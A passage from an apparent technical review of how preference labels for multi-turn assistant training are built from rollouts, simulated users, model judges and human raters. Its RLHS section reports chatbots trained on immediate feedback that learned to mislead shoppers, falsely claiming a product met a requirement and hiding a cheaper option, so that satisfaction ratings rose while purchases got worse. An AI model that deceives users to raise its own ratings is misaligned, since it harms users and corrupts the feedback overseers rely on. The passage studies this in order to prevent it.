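Long and colleagues attribute the plateau to a shortage of labels. Once the coach handles everything a fixed client does, its three candidates all get similar high marks, and few pairs pass the dominance test. The margins are small because they depend on the user as much as on the replies, and good and mediocre replies get the same result with an easy user. A developer whose training stalls might gain more from harder simulated users than from deeper look-ahead.

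The size of the gap is harder to trust. Long and colleagues chose the test client, from the eighth round of the adaptive run, because it gave a fixed coach the most trouble. The coach from the adaptive run had trained against that client and its successors, while the other coach had never encountered it. Familiarity helped in a separate comparison with GPT-5.5, which was prompted with the judge's full scoring rules. Against the eighth-round client, the trained coach led GPT-5.5 by 0.92 points. Against clients from outside the training run, it led by 0.07 with emotional clients and 0.09 with resistant ones, but trailed GPT-5.5 with ambivalent ones.

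## Measurements of the labels themselves

A training experiment tests labels only through the model that learns from them, and many other factors also affect that model. Researchers can also measure labels directly, for example by replaying a branch and counting how often the result changes. Most groups that have done this studied agents, models that act step by step in a software environment, because a program can check whether an agent finished its task. Their numbers need some adjustment before they apply to conversations.

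### How often a replay ends differently

*TSBPO* (Yu, Mu and Zhang, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in two such environments. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent types commands to do tasks such as heating an egg and putting it in the fridge. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it must find and buy a product that matches a request.

Each round of training began with complete attempts at the tasks, 90 in ALFWorld and 96 in WebShop. The algorithm then restored the environment to its state at points along those attempts and had the model continue from each one with the same number of steps left. Each round allowed up to 120 of these continuations in ALFWorld and 128 in WebShop.

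In ALFWorld, an average of 34.50% of the new continuations over 175 rounds ended with the opposite result from the original. In WebShop, the average was 28.38% over 100 rounds.

Many of these reversals occurred even though the first move after the branch point was the same. In 13.16% of all new continuations in ALFWorld and 14.43% in WebShop, the model gave the same first command as before and the environment returned the same observation, but the final result changed. These cases make up about 38% of the reversals in ALFWorld and about half of those in WebShop. The model's prompt at each step shows the task and its last few observations and actions, so the two runs were in practically the same position after that first step. A developer who labeled the step from a single continuation would have marked the same move good or bad depending on which continuation they used.

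These figures are not general error rates, because the algorithm selected for reversals. It considered only points where all the original attempts had ended the same way. It estimated the chance that a new continuation from each point would end differently, then sampled where it expected to find the most points with mixed results. In ALFWorld, the average estimated chance was 47.32% at the points it chose, compared with 25.93% at all eligible points. In WebShop, the averages were 30.51% and 18.54%. The model's output was also more random in training than in the final tests, which probably added reversals. On the other hand, the algorithm excluded points where the original attempts had already ended differently, and results there would presumably have varied the most.

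An older WebShop run, in which the algorithm picked points at random, gives a rough idea of the ordinary rate. Each point got four new continuations, and at 27.68% of the points at least one of them reversed the original result. Under targeted selection the share was 53.16%. The true rate per continuation for the random points in that run lies between about 8%, if all points were equally likely to reverse, and 28%, if some always reversed and the others never did.

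Even an unselected reversal rate would not be the error rate of a label, because a label compares two branches rather than two continuations of one branch. If one branch succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, two continuations of either branch end differently in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases, which is close to the measured rates. With one rollout per branch, the label is right in 64% of cases and wrong in 4%, and the rest are ties. If both branches succeed 80% of the time, the reversal rate is again 32%, but in the 32% of pairs that get a label, which branch it favors is pure chance.

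Replays of a conversation probably vary more than replays of a household task in ALFWorld. ALFWorld normally gives the same response to the same command from the same state, while a simulated user can answer the same turn in many ways, which adds randomness at every exchange. A graded conversation score usually changes less than a pass/fail result, so some of this variation would not show up as a reversal.

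Chance still affects the outcome when an agent is about to answer. In *BranPO*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran search agents with 4 and 7 billion parameters on questions that require facts from several documents, 1,000 from each of two datasets. They stopped the agents just before the final answer and sampled 32 continuations, where the agent could answer or keep searching. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in 32 tries was 10% to 25% higher than the share answered correctly in one try.

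This measure overstates how variable late decisions are for labeling. A state passes if any of 32 tries succeeds, so one with a 2% chance of success per try passes 48% of the time. The measure also counts only failures that turned into successes. But it shows that for many questions, the evidence an agent has gathered doesn't determine whether its answer will be right.

Zhao and colleagues use this variation for training. They keep a new continuation only if its result differs from the original one. On hard questions, they move the cut further back and try again until they find one or run out of budget. This search will collect some results that differ only by chance. The risk is smaller in their method because the update covers every step after the cut, so the step that decided the result gets some of the credit. A dialogue developer who attached the same label to the divergent turn alone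 would lose this protection.

### Branch points that produce no pair

Rollout outcomes alone don't provide a label when both branches end the same way. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Skill or Skip?*, where they trained agents to decide whether to call a "skill", a stored procedure for a common task such as cancelling an order. At a chosen point, the agent continued from the same prefix both with and without the skill, and each continuation ran to the end. The researchers preferred a success to a failure. If both continuations succeeded, they preferred the one with fewer steps, and if both failed, they discarded the pair.

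They ran four rollouts at each branch point, and an even split would give two to each option.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing branch points in ALFWorld, starting from an 8-billion-parameter agent that succeeded on 75.8% of test games.

| Branch points | Pairs kept per game | Pairs that favored calling the skill | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every point where the agent called a skill | 0.18 | 31.0% | 82.8% |
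| Random points | 0.68 | 15.7% | 80.5% |
| Points where the agent's next words were most uncertain | 0.57 | 24.1% | 82.8% |

Branching at every skill call produced one usable pair in every five or six games. Chen, Lin and colleagues explain that at many of these points the agent reached the same final outcome with and without the skill. Their table gives the number of pairs per game, not the share of branch points that tied. The method selects at most six uncertain points per game. If every game supplied six and no point gave more than one pair, fewer than one in ten of these points produced a label.

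Most of the surviving pairs favored skipping the skill. The rule on length probably explains part of this, since a needless call adds steps to a run that would have succeeded anyway. The rule recovers some labels from ties, like the one Zhang, Knox and Choi used when a clarifying question and a direct answer tied. But length is also noisy, because one extra polite message from a simulated user could determine which of two equally successful replies is marked "chosen".

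The way of choosing branch points had little effect on the trained agent. Chen, Lin and colleagues trained on the same number of pairs for each method, and the success rates are consistent with a test set of 128 games, so the lead over random points amounts to three games. The benefit was less sampling, since branching at uncertain points took about a third as much as branching at every skill call and reached the same final success rate.

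Their closest data to dialogue comes from Tau-bench, a set of airline and retail customer-service tasks in which a model plays the customer. They compared 181 pairs of whole runs on the same tasks, with one run in each pair having access to skills and the other not. With skills, the outcome did not clearly change in 127 pairs (70.2%), improved in 34 and got worse in 20. Across all four of their comparisons, 78.2% of the 513 pairs showed no clear effect.

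Two runs of the same task can also differ by luck. If skills had made no difference on Tau-bench, the 54 changed outcomes would have split about evenly, and the actual split of 34 to 20 is a little under two standard errors from even. Many of these 54 pairs may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the skills. Adding a library of procedures is a bigger change than rewording one reply, so two replies to the same customer would probably lead to the same outcome even more often.

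### Small and large score gaps in training

Baruch and colleagues dropped counseling pairs whose scores were less than 0.1 apart, but they did not test the effect of this threshold. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the score gap, using a model judge's scores instead of rollout scores. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each reply to a prompt on a scale from 0 to 9. They then built three sets of pairs, with gaps of 1, of 2 or 3, and of 4 or more. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set and averaged the results over six benchmarks of skills such as coding, mathematics and following instructions.

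The middle set did best, beating the small-gap set by 1.29 points on average and the large-gap set by 5.42. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the small-gap set was only 0.2 points behind the middle set, while the large-gap set was 11.8 points behind. He and colleagues report consistent results with other prompts and a different judge.

Small-gap pairs were slightly less useful than the middle set but far more useful than pairs with an obvious winner. When He and colleagues added the gap rule to a pipeline with 14,000 pairs, the average score rose only from 42.15 to 42.60. Also requiring the chosen reply to have a high mark raised it to 43.96.

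The sets were about the same size, so the experiment compares only the kinds of pairs. It doesn't measure the disadvantage of having less data after discarding all the small-gap pairs.

Another experiment by He and colleagues also supports learning from fine distinctions. They grouped prompts by how much the judge's scores varied across five replies from different models. Training on prompts with little variation produced better models than training on prompts with more, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, and by 4.6 points on ArenaHard.

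These results don't apply directly to outcome labels. The judge scored without random sampling, so a one-point gap reflects a stable judgment, even if that judgment is wrong. A small gap between two averages of a few rollouts is mostly due to chance, so the pair may favor the worse branch.

Large gaps also mean different things under the two methods. When a judge scores the immediate turn from 0 to 9, a gap of 4 or more means that the rejected reply got 5 at most. The model probably learns little from such a pair, because it only has to avoid a plainly poor reply. With rollouts, two replies can both read well and still have very different branch values, as in the football example. Those pairs may be the most useful ones that rollouts can find, and a rule against large gaps would remove them.

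### Errors that more rollouts cannot remove

In the earlier example of overly helpful simulated users, extra rollouts made a wrong label more likely. A biased judge of the finished conversation has the same effect, and one formula covers both. Let *V_A* and *V_B* be the true values of two branches, with real users and a faultless judge. Let *b_A* and *b_B* be the amounts by which the simulator and the judge together overstate each branch. As the number of rollouts grows, the measured margin settles at

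$$(V_A - V_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

The label is wrong when the errors in the two branches' scores favor the weaker branch by more than the true margin. A simulated user who is equally easy to please in both branches doesn't change the label, because the errors cancel.

Suppose two coaching replies lead to sessions whose true average quality is 3.6 and 3.4 on a five-point scale. The judge adds 0.3 when the client sounds pleased, which happens in every session after the weaker reply and in none after the stronger one. With enough rollouts, the measured averages approach 3.6 and 3.7. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, about the spread in the counseling study of Baruch and colleagues, the label is wrong 61% of the time with 10 rollouts per branch, 81% with 100, and 99.7% with 1,000. At 1,000 rollouts, a typical 95% interval for the stronger reply's measured margin over the weaker one runs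 from −0.17 to −0.03, so the wrong label would pass an ordinary significance test.

### Simulated users that hide a difference

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the simulated user matters by training copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with reinforcement learning and changing only the model that played the user. One simulator was an ordinary chat model instructed to act as a user, the usual choice. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Two model judges, given the user's hidden goal, scored each conversation of up to five exchanges.

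The researchers then tested every assistant with every simulator. The scores below run from 0 to 100. They are comparable only within a row because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
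| Second fine-tuned simulator, built from other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the role-player would find the two assistants equally good, both about 20 points better than the untrained one. The intervals on those scores are only ±0.2 points, so more conversations with the role-player would not reveal the difference of almost 10 points in the other rows.

Suh and colleagues had 283 people do writing tasks with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of choices against the untrained assistant, with an interval from 46.5% to 54.9%, so its 20-point gain in simulation brought no detectable benefit with real people. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player.

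This study compares whole assistants, not two replies to one prefix. But a rollout label also depends on a simulated user and a judge, since it compares two sets of conversations that share both. If assistants that people can tell apart get equal scores in conversations with a simulated user, the scores of two single replies deserve no more trust.

Looking further ahead may make the problem worse. When Suh and colleagues tested with the fine-tuned simulator, scores fell in later turns, and they fell faster for an assistant trained with a role-player than for one trained with that simulator. In tests with the role-player, the gap between the two assistants stayed about the same throughout. Simulating more turns to reduce the error from stopping early also gives the simulator more turns in which to drift from real behavior.

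Using a larger model to simulate the user produced a significantly better assistant when the simulator was fine-tuned, but not when it was a role-player. On WildBench, a set of difficult tasks from real users with a checklist for each, the assistant trained with a role-player met 53.6% of the checklist items. Starting from real opening messages raised this to 56.6%, and adding personalities such as an impatient user raised it to 57.7%. Replacing the role-player's 14-billion-parameter model with a newer 32-billion-parameter one raised it to 59.2%, but the resulting assistant won only 52.3% of comparisons with the one trained on the smaller model, which is not a significant lead. The assistant trained with a 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator met 61.5% of the items. Increasing that simulator to 32 billion parameters raised this to 64.8%, and the resulting assistant won 56.8% of comparisons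 with the one trained on the smaller simulator, a significant lead. Suh and colleagues suspect that a larger role-player only writes more fluently, while a larger fine-tuned model learns the habits of real users more closely.

The fine-tuned simulators may have a slight advantage on WildBench because its tasks come from the same collection as their training data, although the researchers kept the test conversations separate. The study with people does not have this weakness.

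The size of the error depended on the kind of task. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with the role-player by 12.9 points on creative writing and 10.2 on editing, but the two did not differ significantly on mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on a task with a correct answer depends more on problem-solving ability than on how the assistant deals with the user. Rollout labels are probably safest for such tasks. Labels for tasks like writing a document or counseling are more exposed to the simulator's faults, and usually require a model judge as well.

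### Judges of whole conversations

When no program can check the outcome, a model has to score the finished conversation. Reward models could do this with little compute, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MUSIC* that most of them are trained on the wrong examples, because the pairs in the usual preference datasets are either two single replies or two conversations that differ only in the last turn. A reward model trained this way may judge a rollout largely by its last reply, which can come several exchanges after the turn where the branches diverge.

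Their remedy is to create pairs that differ at every turn. Starting from an existing prefix, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes both the user's and the assistant's turns in two separate continuations of up to five exchanges. In one of them, a hidden instruction at each turn makes the assistant answer a slightly different request from the one the user made. That conversation is labeled as rejected without anyone judging it. Li, Zhang and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones, then trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture and a second reward model on the ordinary pairs alone.

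To compare the reward models, they had an assistant write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns, and one of the reward models chose the reply that continued the conversation. Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the finished conversations in pairs, reading each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for position. It preferred the conversations in which the reward model with the extra training had chosen the replies, and that model's lead generally grew with the number of candidates.

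The evidence is weak because the same model wrote the extra training pairs and picked the winners, and no human judged the results. Some of the improvement may be closer agreement with Gemini's judgments. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using language models for both writing and judging may introduce those models' biases.

The experiments also did not test how well either reward model scores a finished rollout, since both were used to choose between candidate replies one turn at a time. The artificial pairs are also cruder than real branches. In each pair, one assistant misreads the request at every turn, whereas two real branches may differ in a single reply and then continue under the same policy. It is much easier to tell a consistently careless assistant from a careful one than to trace the effect of one question through five exchanges.

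The new reward model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better reply, with 87.2% accuracy, up from 85.7%. A higher score on this test does not guarantee better training labels. He et al. compared a specialized reward model that scored 94.3 on RewardBench with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 84.0. The model trained on Llama's labels did better on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average.

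Averaging a judge's repeated marks does not fix its errors either. When He and colleagues averaged five randomly sampled marks for each reply, the trained model scored 1.9 points lower than with a single mark taken without random sampling. Averaging should have removed some of the sampling noise, so noise was evidently not the main problem with those labels.

### Judges and outcomes on the same branches

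A direct test of immediate-turn judgment would compare a judge's labels, based on reading the divergent turns, with labels from playing out the same branches, and count how often they agree. None of the six studies above reports this count, though other studies may. The closest result in an earlier section is Kazemnejad and colleagues' finding that value networks ranked alternative steps in mathematical reasoning barely better than chance, but those networks are not judges that read a turn and assess its quality.

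Chen, Lin and colleagues offer an indirect clue. For each pair of runs, they used a common measure of similarity in meaning to compare the skill's description with the task's. The average was 0.721 when skills improved the outcome and 0.719 when they made it worse, so relevance alone could not have distinguished helpful skills from harmful ones. This doesn't show that a capable model judge would fail, because it would consider much more than relevance.

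In one of their cases, a user wants to buy 100 shares at a limit price of $150. Without a skill for placing stock orders, the agent places the order at that price and it goes through. With the skill, the agent calls it, looks up the current price of $227.16 and orders at that price instead, and the order fails because the account has too little money. Calling the skill looks like the obvious choice at the time, but the mistake appears two steps later.

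Any count of agreement would need a correction, because outcome labels contain errors too. If the outcome label is right with probability *a* and the judge with probability *j*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$g = aj + (1-a)(1-j)$$

When two branches have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, 14 rollouts per branch give the right label about 70% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with the outcome label in only 70% of cases, and a judge that is right 70% of the time would agree in 58%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. A developer who knows roughly how reliable the outcome labels are can estimate the judge's accuracy as *j* = (*g* + *a* − 1)/(2*a* − 1), where *g* is the rate of agreement and *a* is the accuracy of the outcome labels.

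The correction fails if the errors are not independent. When the same model judges the divergent turn and scores the finished rollouts, a bias toward long or agreeable replies in both labels raises their agreement without making either more accurate. The comparison is most informative when a program or a different model checks the outcome.

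## What people judge at one turn and after the outcome

Annotators who choose between candidate replies at each turn see how their choice works out as the conversation continues, but nobody asks them to revise their earlier labels. Researchers have also asked people to rate whole conversations, and one group had people rate a conversation again after learning its outcome.

### Choosing turn by turn and judging whole conversations

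The 2022 study *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* tested five ways of having crowdworkers compare chatbots. In the turn-by-turn method, a worker played an assigned persona for six exchanges and chose between two chatbots' replies at each one. In two whole-conversation methods, a worker read two finished conversations side by side, one from each chatbot, and chose the better speaker. One of these methods used conversations between a person and the chatbot, and the other used conversations between two copies of the chatbot. In the last two methods, workers evaluated one chatbot at a time, either marking each reply during the chat or scoring the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end.

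Each comparison was between BlenderBot 3B, an open chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, and one of three other models: the same model without a minimum reply length, a much smaller version, and a version trained on Reddit threads without further training on dialogue. For each of these models and each question workers were asked, the researchers collected an average of 231 choices between single replies or 324 choices between whole conversations, either of which took about six hours of work. The table shows how often workers chose BlenderBot 3B when asked which reply or speaker they would prefer in a long conversation.

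| Rival | Single turns, from the second on | Whole conversations with a person | Whole conversations between two copies | Scores from 1 to 5 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 67% | 77% | 82% | 58% |
| Much smaller model | 52% | 56% | 55% | 60% |
| No dialogue training | 82% | 70% | 66% | 71% |

Turn-by-turn choices were best at showing the weakness of the chatbot without dialogue training. Its replies often didn't fit what the worker had just written, and the researchers suspect that this was obvious to someone in the middle of the chat but less so to someone reading it later. Whole conversations were better at revealing a difference in length, which adds up over several turns. The differences on the smaller model are too small to rank the methods, and the researchers say that they would need to compare many more pairs of models to find a general rule.

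Unlike the readers of whole conversations, the turn-by-turn judges had written the messages that the chatbots answered. Taking part may affect judgments as much as how much of the conversation the judge sees.

All of the differences also lasted through the entire conversation. A preference pair differs in one turn, and the same assistant writes everything after it, so a reader of two finished branches has less evidence for telling them apart than these workers had. When the researchers compared each worker's final score with that worker's marks for individual replies, later replies had more influence, which they describe as a possible recency bias. The last few turns may be better evidence of how a conversation went, but a person who scores a finished rollout this way gives the divergent turn little direct weight, and it counts mainly through its effect on the ending.

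People's choices at a single turn can also depend on trivial features. In the first exchange, workers chose the much smaller model's reply over BlenderBot 3B's 74% of the time. The researchers think this may be because the smaller model more often opened with "Hi" or "Hello". From the second exchange on, workers chose the two models' replies almost equally often.

### The same annotators at both levels

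Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *INTERMT*, had one team of thirty full-time annotators rate both individual turns and whole conversations. The conversations mix text and images. For example, a user might ask for a living room design and then for a darker sofa. Language models wrote both sides, producing one to three follow-up questions at each step and two to four replies to each question, so the conversations form trees. The annotators scored each turn from 0 to 3 on four qualities, such as whether it fit the earlier conversation. They then scored the whole conversation on five others, such as whether the assistant had completed the crucial steps in order. At both levels they also chose the better of two candidates.

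The annotators agreed on 82.8% to 86.3% of judgments about turns (84.8% on average) and 80.6% to 83.7% of judgments about whole conversations (82.2% on average). Whole conversations were therefore only slightly harder to agree on. These figures do not correct for chance, which could account for a good part of the agreement on a four-point scale if most scores are high. Asking annotators to explain their scores in writing increased agreement by 1.7 to 4.6 points on the three qualities where the published table allows a comparison, less than the 5 to 10 points claimed in the text.

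Judgments of single turns and whole conversations are related but not interchangeable. Chen, Hong and colleagues found that a reply could score well on its own while the conversation drifted away from what the user wanted and skipped key steps. Judge models they trained on ratings from one level also worked on the other, and transferred better from whole conversations to turns than the reverse. They suggest that people's judgments of whole conversations are more stable, while judgments of single turns depend more on context. Even so, they recommend training on turn-level preferences, because models trained directly on conversation-level ones often missed finer distinctions.

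Language models were poor substitutes for the annotators. When GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini chose between two candidates, they matched the human choice 50% to 54% of the time for turns and 51% to 55% for whole conversations, while chance would give 50%. Newer models may do better, and the task includes judging pictures. A developer who lets a model score rollouts should still check it first against people on the same kind of conversation.

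Agreement between annotators shows that they share a standard, but that standard may not predict results. Nobody in this project was the user or checked whether a real user would have got what they needed.

### What the user writes next

Annotators also differ from the people who use an assistant. For this reason, *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) drew labels from real users' reactions. It used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn conversations for signs of satisfaction, such as "thank you", and dissatisfaction, such as a request to revise the answer. The conversations came from WildChat, which Suh and colleagues used to train simulated users. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447.

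The reply that drew the complaint becomes the rejected half of the pair. GPT-4 then summarizes what the user seems to have wanted and writes the chosen reply with that summary in its instructions. The complaint serves as a look-ahead of one message, and it is more realistic than any simulation because the actual user wrote it. But the user never saw the chosen reply, which is GPT-4's guess at what would have pleased them.

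Shi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare the two replies in 500 pairs, with and without the summary of the user's preferences. When it didn't have the summary, it often favored replies written without regard to those preferences. With the summary as a checklist, its choices moved toward what the user had asked for. The test is partly circular, because the same summary had guided the writing of the chosen reply. Still, GPT-4 compared the same two replies both times, and its choices depended on information that only appeared in the next message.

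This kind of label is scarce, since about 87% of the conversations contained no signal either way. A user who was misled but left content also looks the same as one who was helped.

### A shopper who cannot see the product details

*RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of judgments before and after an outcome. Its main test is set in an online store. A shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a TV with 8K resolution, and the store offers three options. A table lists each option's price and marks each of eight features as present, absent or unspecified. Only the chatbot can see the table, so the shopper has to ask it about the options.

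The shopper then buys one option or nothing, and the purchase gets a score called true utility:

- 0 if the shopper buys nothing;
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement;
- otherwise, the lowest price of any option that meets it, divided by the price paid.

In one test case, options A and C both had 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B cost $1,010, and its resolution was unspecified. Buying C scores 1 and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback correctly told the shopper that A and C had 8K resolution, then recommended B as the cheapest 8K set, and the shopper bought it.

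The language model Llama 3.1 70B produced the training labels by playing a shopper who visited two stores, talked to the chatbot in each, made a decision and said which store's service was more satisfactory. For immediate feedback, it answered without learning anything more. For "partial hindsight", it first found out whether the product it had bought met the requirement. For "oracle hindsight", it received all the hidden information. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 preferences for each task this way. Each label compares two complete store visits, not two replies to the same prefix.

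### How a reply can raise its own rating

Liang and colleagues explain the failure of immediate feedback with two definitions. Let *s* be the true state of the world, here the products' real features. Let *z* be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, and let *U*(*s*, *z*) be the expected utility of what the shopper then does. In slightly simplified notation,

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

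The shopper behaves the same way in both formulas, which differ only in where the facts come from. The foresight value takes them from *b*, the rater's belief after the conversation, while the hindsight value takes them from *W*, a separate model of the world that does not take the conversation as input.

Suppose that none of the three TVs has 8K. One chatbot claims that option C does and that it is the cheapest. The shopper is 90% sure of this and buys it, so the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Another chatbot says that none has 8K, and the shopper leaves, for a value of 0. A rater who sees only the conversation will prefer the false answer. The hindsight values are −1 and 0, so the order reverses.

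The chatbot can therefore raise an immediate rating either by helping the shopper or by making the shopper expect too much, which is often easier. Training on immediate ratings rewards both. The chatbot cannot raise a hindsight rating by changing the shopper's expectations, because nothing it writes affects *W*. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when *W* is inaccurate, since its errors do not depend on the reply.

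That last claim is right about deception, but an inaccurate world model can still do harm. If *W* wrongly simulates a certain brand as always having 8K, training will teach the chatbot to recommend that brand, because hindsight removes only the errors that the reply itself causes.

Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from stopping the outcome too early. If the rater sees *N* steps of what follows, the difference between two conversations' values can be off by at most

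$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}\,(\bar r - \underline r)$$

where γ is the discount factor and the bracket is the range of the reward at a single step. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 9 times that range when the rater sees nothing of the future, 1.1 times at 20 steps and about 0.1 times at 44. In the store, a single fact settles the matter, so a much shorter look ahead is enough. The proof also assumes that the outcomes the rater sees are accurate.

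### Training on labels from before and after the outcome

These results are for Llama 2 7B, and both measures range from −1 to 1. The simulated shopper gives the satisfaction rating.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
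| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by Llama 2 7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Immediate feedback produced almost perfect ratings but bad purchases. Since the lowest possible score is −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something that did not meet their requirement. PPO did significantly worse than DPO here. It optimizes the rating more aggressively, which does more harm when the rating is wrong.

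The hindsight models were far better, but 0.18 is a modest score, since a chatbot that persuaded every shopper to leave would score 0. The best possible average is below 1 because in some scenarios no product meets the requirement. When Llama 2 7B simulated the outcomes instead of the 70-billion-parameter model, utility fell only to 0.12, which supports the claim that the method tolerates an imperfect world model.

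Tests on restaurant recommendations and course advice with Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern. The effects also extended beyond the training task. Immediate feedback from the store cut Llama 3 8B's question-answering accuracy from 0.57 to 0.50 on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize invented facts. Accuracy was 0.58 with hindsight feedback.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B with people, one trained by DPO on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. They recruited 200 participants on Prolific, a site for paid studies, and used ten shopping scenarios, assigning ten people per model to each. Participants saw a requirement and three items with hidden features. They could ask about the feature, ask about the price or decide. A second round let them do anything they had skipped. The chatbot's answers were generated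 in advance.

After deciding, each participant rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the item, and the regret rate is the share who returned it.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
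| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, people could not tell the two chatbots apart. Afterwards, their ratings of the two differed by more than a point, and nearly two thirds of the buyers who had used the first chatbot returned the item.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of how well one person's rating would work as a label for this pair of chatbots. If we pick one participant at random from each group and assume that ratings are normally distributed, the hindsight-trained chatbot gets the higher rating 49% of the time before the outcome, which is about chance, and about 71% of the time after it.

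People's immediate ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005) but not for the other chatbot (p = 0.47). With 100 people, these p-values imply correlations of about 0.34 and 0.07. The ratings were somewhat informative when the chatbot was honest, but not when it had learned to please people. An annotator who labels replies from an untrained model may therefore do reasonably well at first and get worse as training proceeds.

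### How far the shopping result carries

The study had 200 participants but very few distinct conversations. Everyone who asked the same question in the same scenario got the same text, because the chatbot's answers were written in advance. A false claim in that text could mislead all ten people. The published p-values, as low as 4 × 10⁻⁹, were calculated as if the participants were independent. They support the claim that these particular answers led to worse purchases, but ten scenarios are weaker evidence of how the two models behave in general. Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight model did consistently better across scenarios. If that means all ten, the probability of this happening by chance is about one in a thousand under a sign test.

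The task also withholds the information an immediate judge needs. The shopper can't see the table, so even a careful one couldn't tell that option B's resolution was unspecified. A judge who had the table could catch the false claim without simulation. Liang and colleagues did not test such a judge, so their result is evidence against judging without the facts, but not necessarily against judging before the outcome is known. In practice, immediate judges often lack the facts, because an annotator rarely has an answer key for someone else's problem. But a developer who has one should try giving it to the immediate judge first, since this takes much less computation than a rollout.

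A store visit also differs from a branch in the middle of a conversation. Each chatbot wrote every answer in its conversations, and a whole conversation can contain several misleading claims. In a branch that starts from a single different turn, the assistant might later correct a false claim or repeat it. The two branches would usually differ less than the two chatbots did, so detecting the difference would take more ratings.

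The participants also hadn't lost any money. Someone who had paid $1,010 for the wrong TV might be angrier than someone who reads on a screen that the item does not qualify, and that anger would probably widen the gap after the outcome.

Finally, people took part only in testing, but a separate check by Liang and colleagues supports using a model for the labels. In ten training scenarios, 30 people each dealt with two stores and said which they preferred. The majority agreed with Llama 3.1 70B in all ten, and participants made the same purchase decisions as the model 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, the true rate of majority agreement could still be as low as 74%, and majority voting hides how much individuals disagreed.

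### What a success score leaves out

Feedback given in hindsight is limited by what the outcome reveals. Liang and colleagues describe a case in which partial hindsight failed. A shopper needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them at $950, option B had them at $770, and the table did not specify for option C. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight said that only A met the requirement, and the shopper paid $180 more than necessary. The simulated shopper whose feedback trained this chatbot learned whether the purchased item qualified but nothing about the other items, so the chatbot was not penalized for hiding B.

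Even the full utility measure doesn't reflect most of what happens in the conversation. A conversation scores 0 if the shopper leaves, whether the chatbot honestly explained that nothing was suitable or was so rude that the shopper gave up. It scores 1 if the purchase meets the requirement at the lowest price, however much pressure the chatbot applied.

In the 2022 comparison of chatbots, workers who preferred the version with dialogue training wrote that its replies followed on from theirs or acknowledged what they had written. Others chose shorter replies because they were simple and direct. The signs of dissatisfaction that Shi and colleagues looked for included the assistant ignoring the user's request and writing in the wrong style. BLEU scores and test results don't measure these qualities. A developer can have a model judge add marks for tone, as Wu and colleagues did for interactivity,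 but the label then depends on which tones that judge rates highly.

Some qualities of a reply are also independent of the outcome. An insulting reply is bad even if the user laughs it off and gets the right answer two turns later, and so is a reply that reveals someone else's private details. An outcome label might mark either as chosen, but a person who read only that turn would reject it.

Harm to people outside the conversation is a more serious gap, because a score based on the user's goal treats fulfilling a harmful request as a success. Shi and colleagues ran into this problem when learning preferences from satisfied and dissatisfied users, some of whom wanted explicit or otherwise harmful content. They added an instruction that chosen replies should be safe, and an automatic filter removed some conversations. A rollout system needs a similar safeguard, such as a separate check of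 each divergent turn that can reject it regardless of the outcome.

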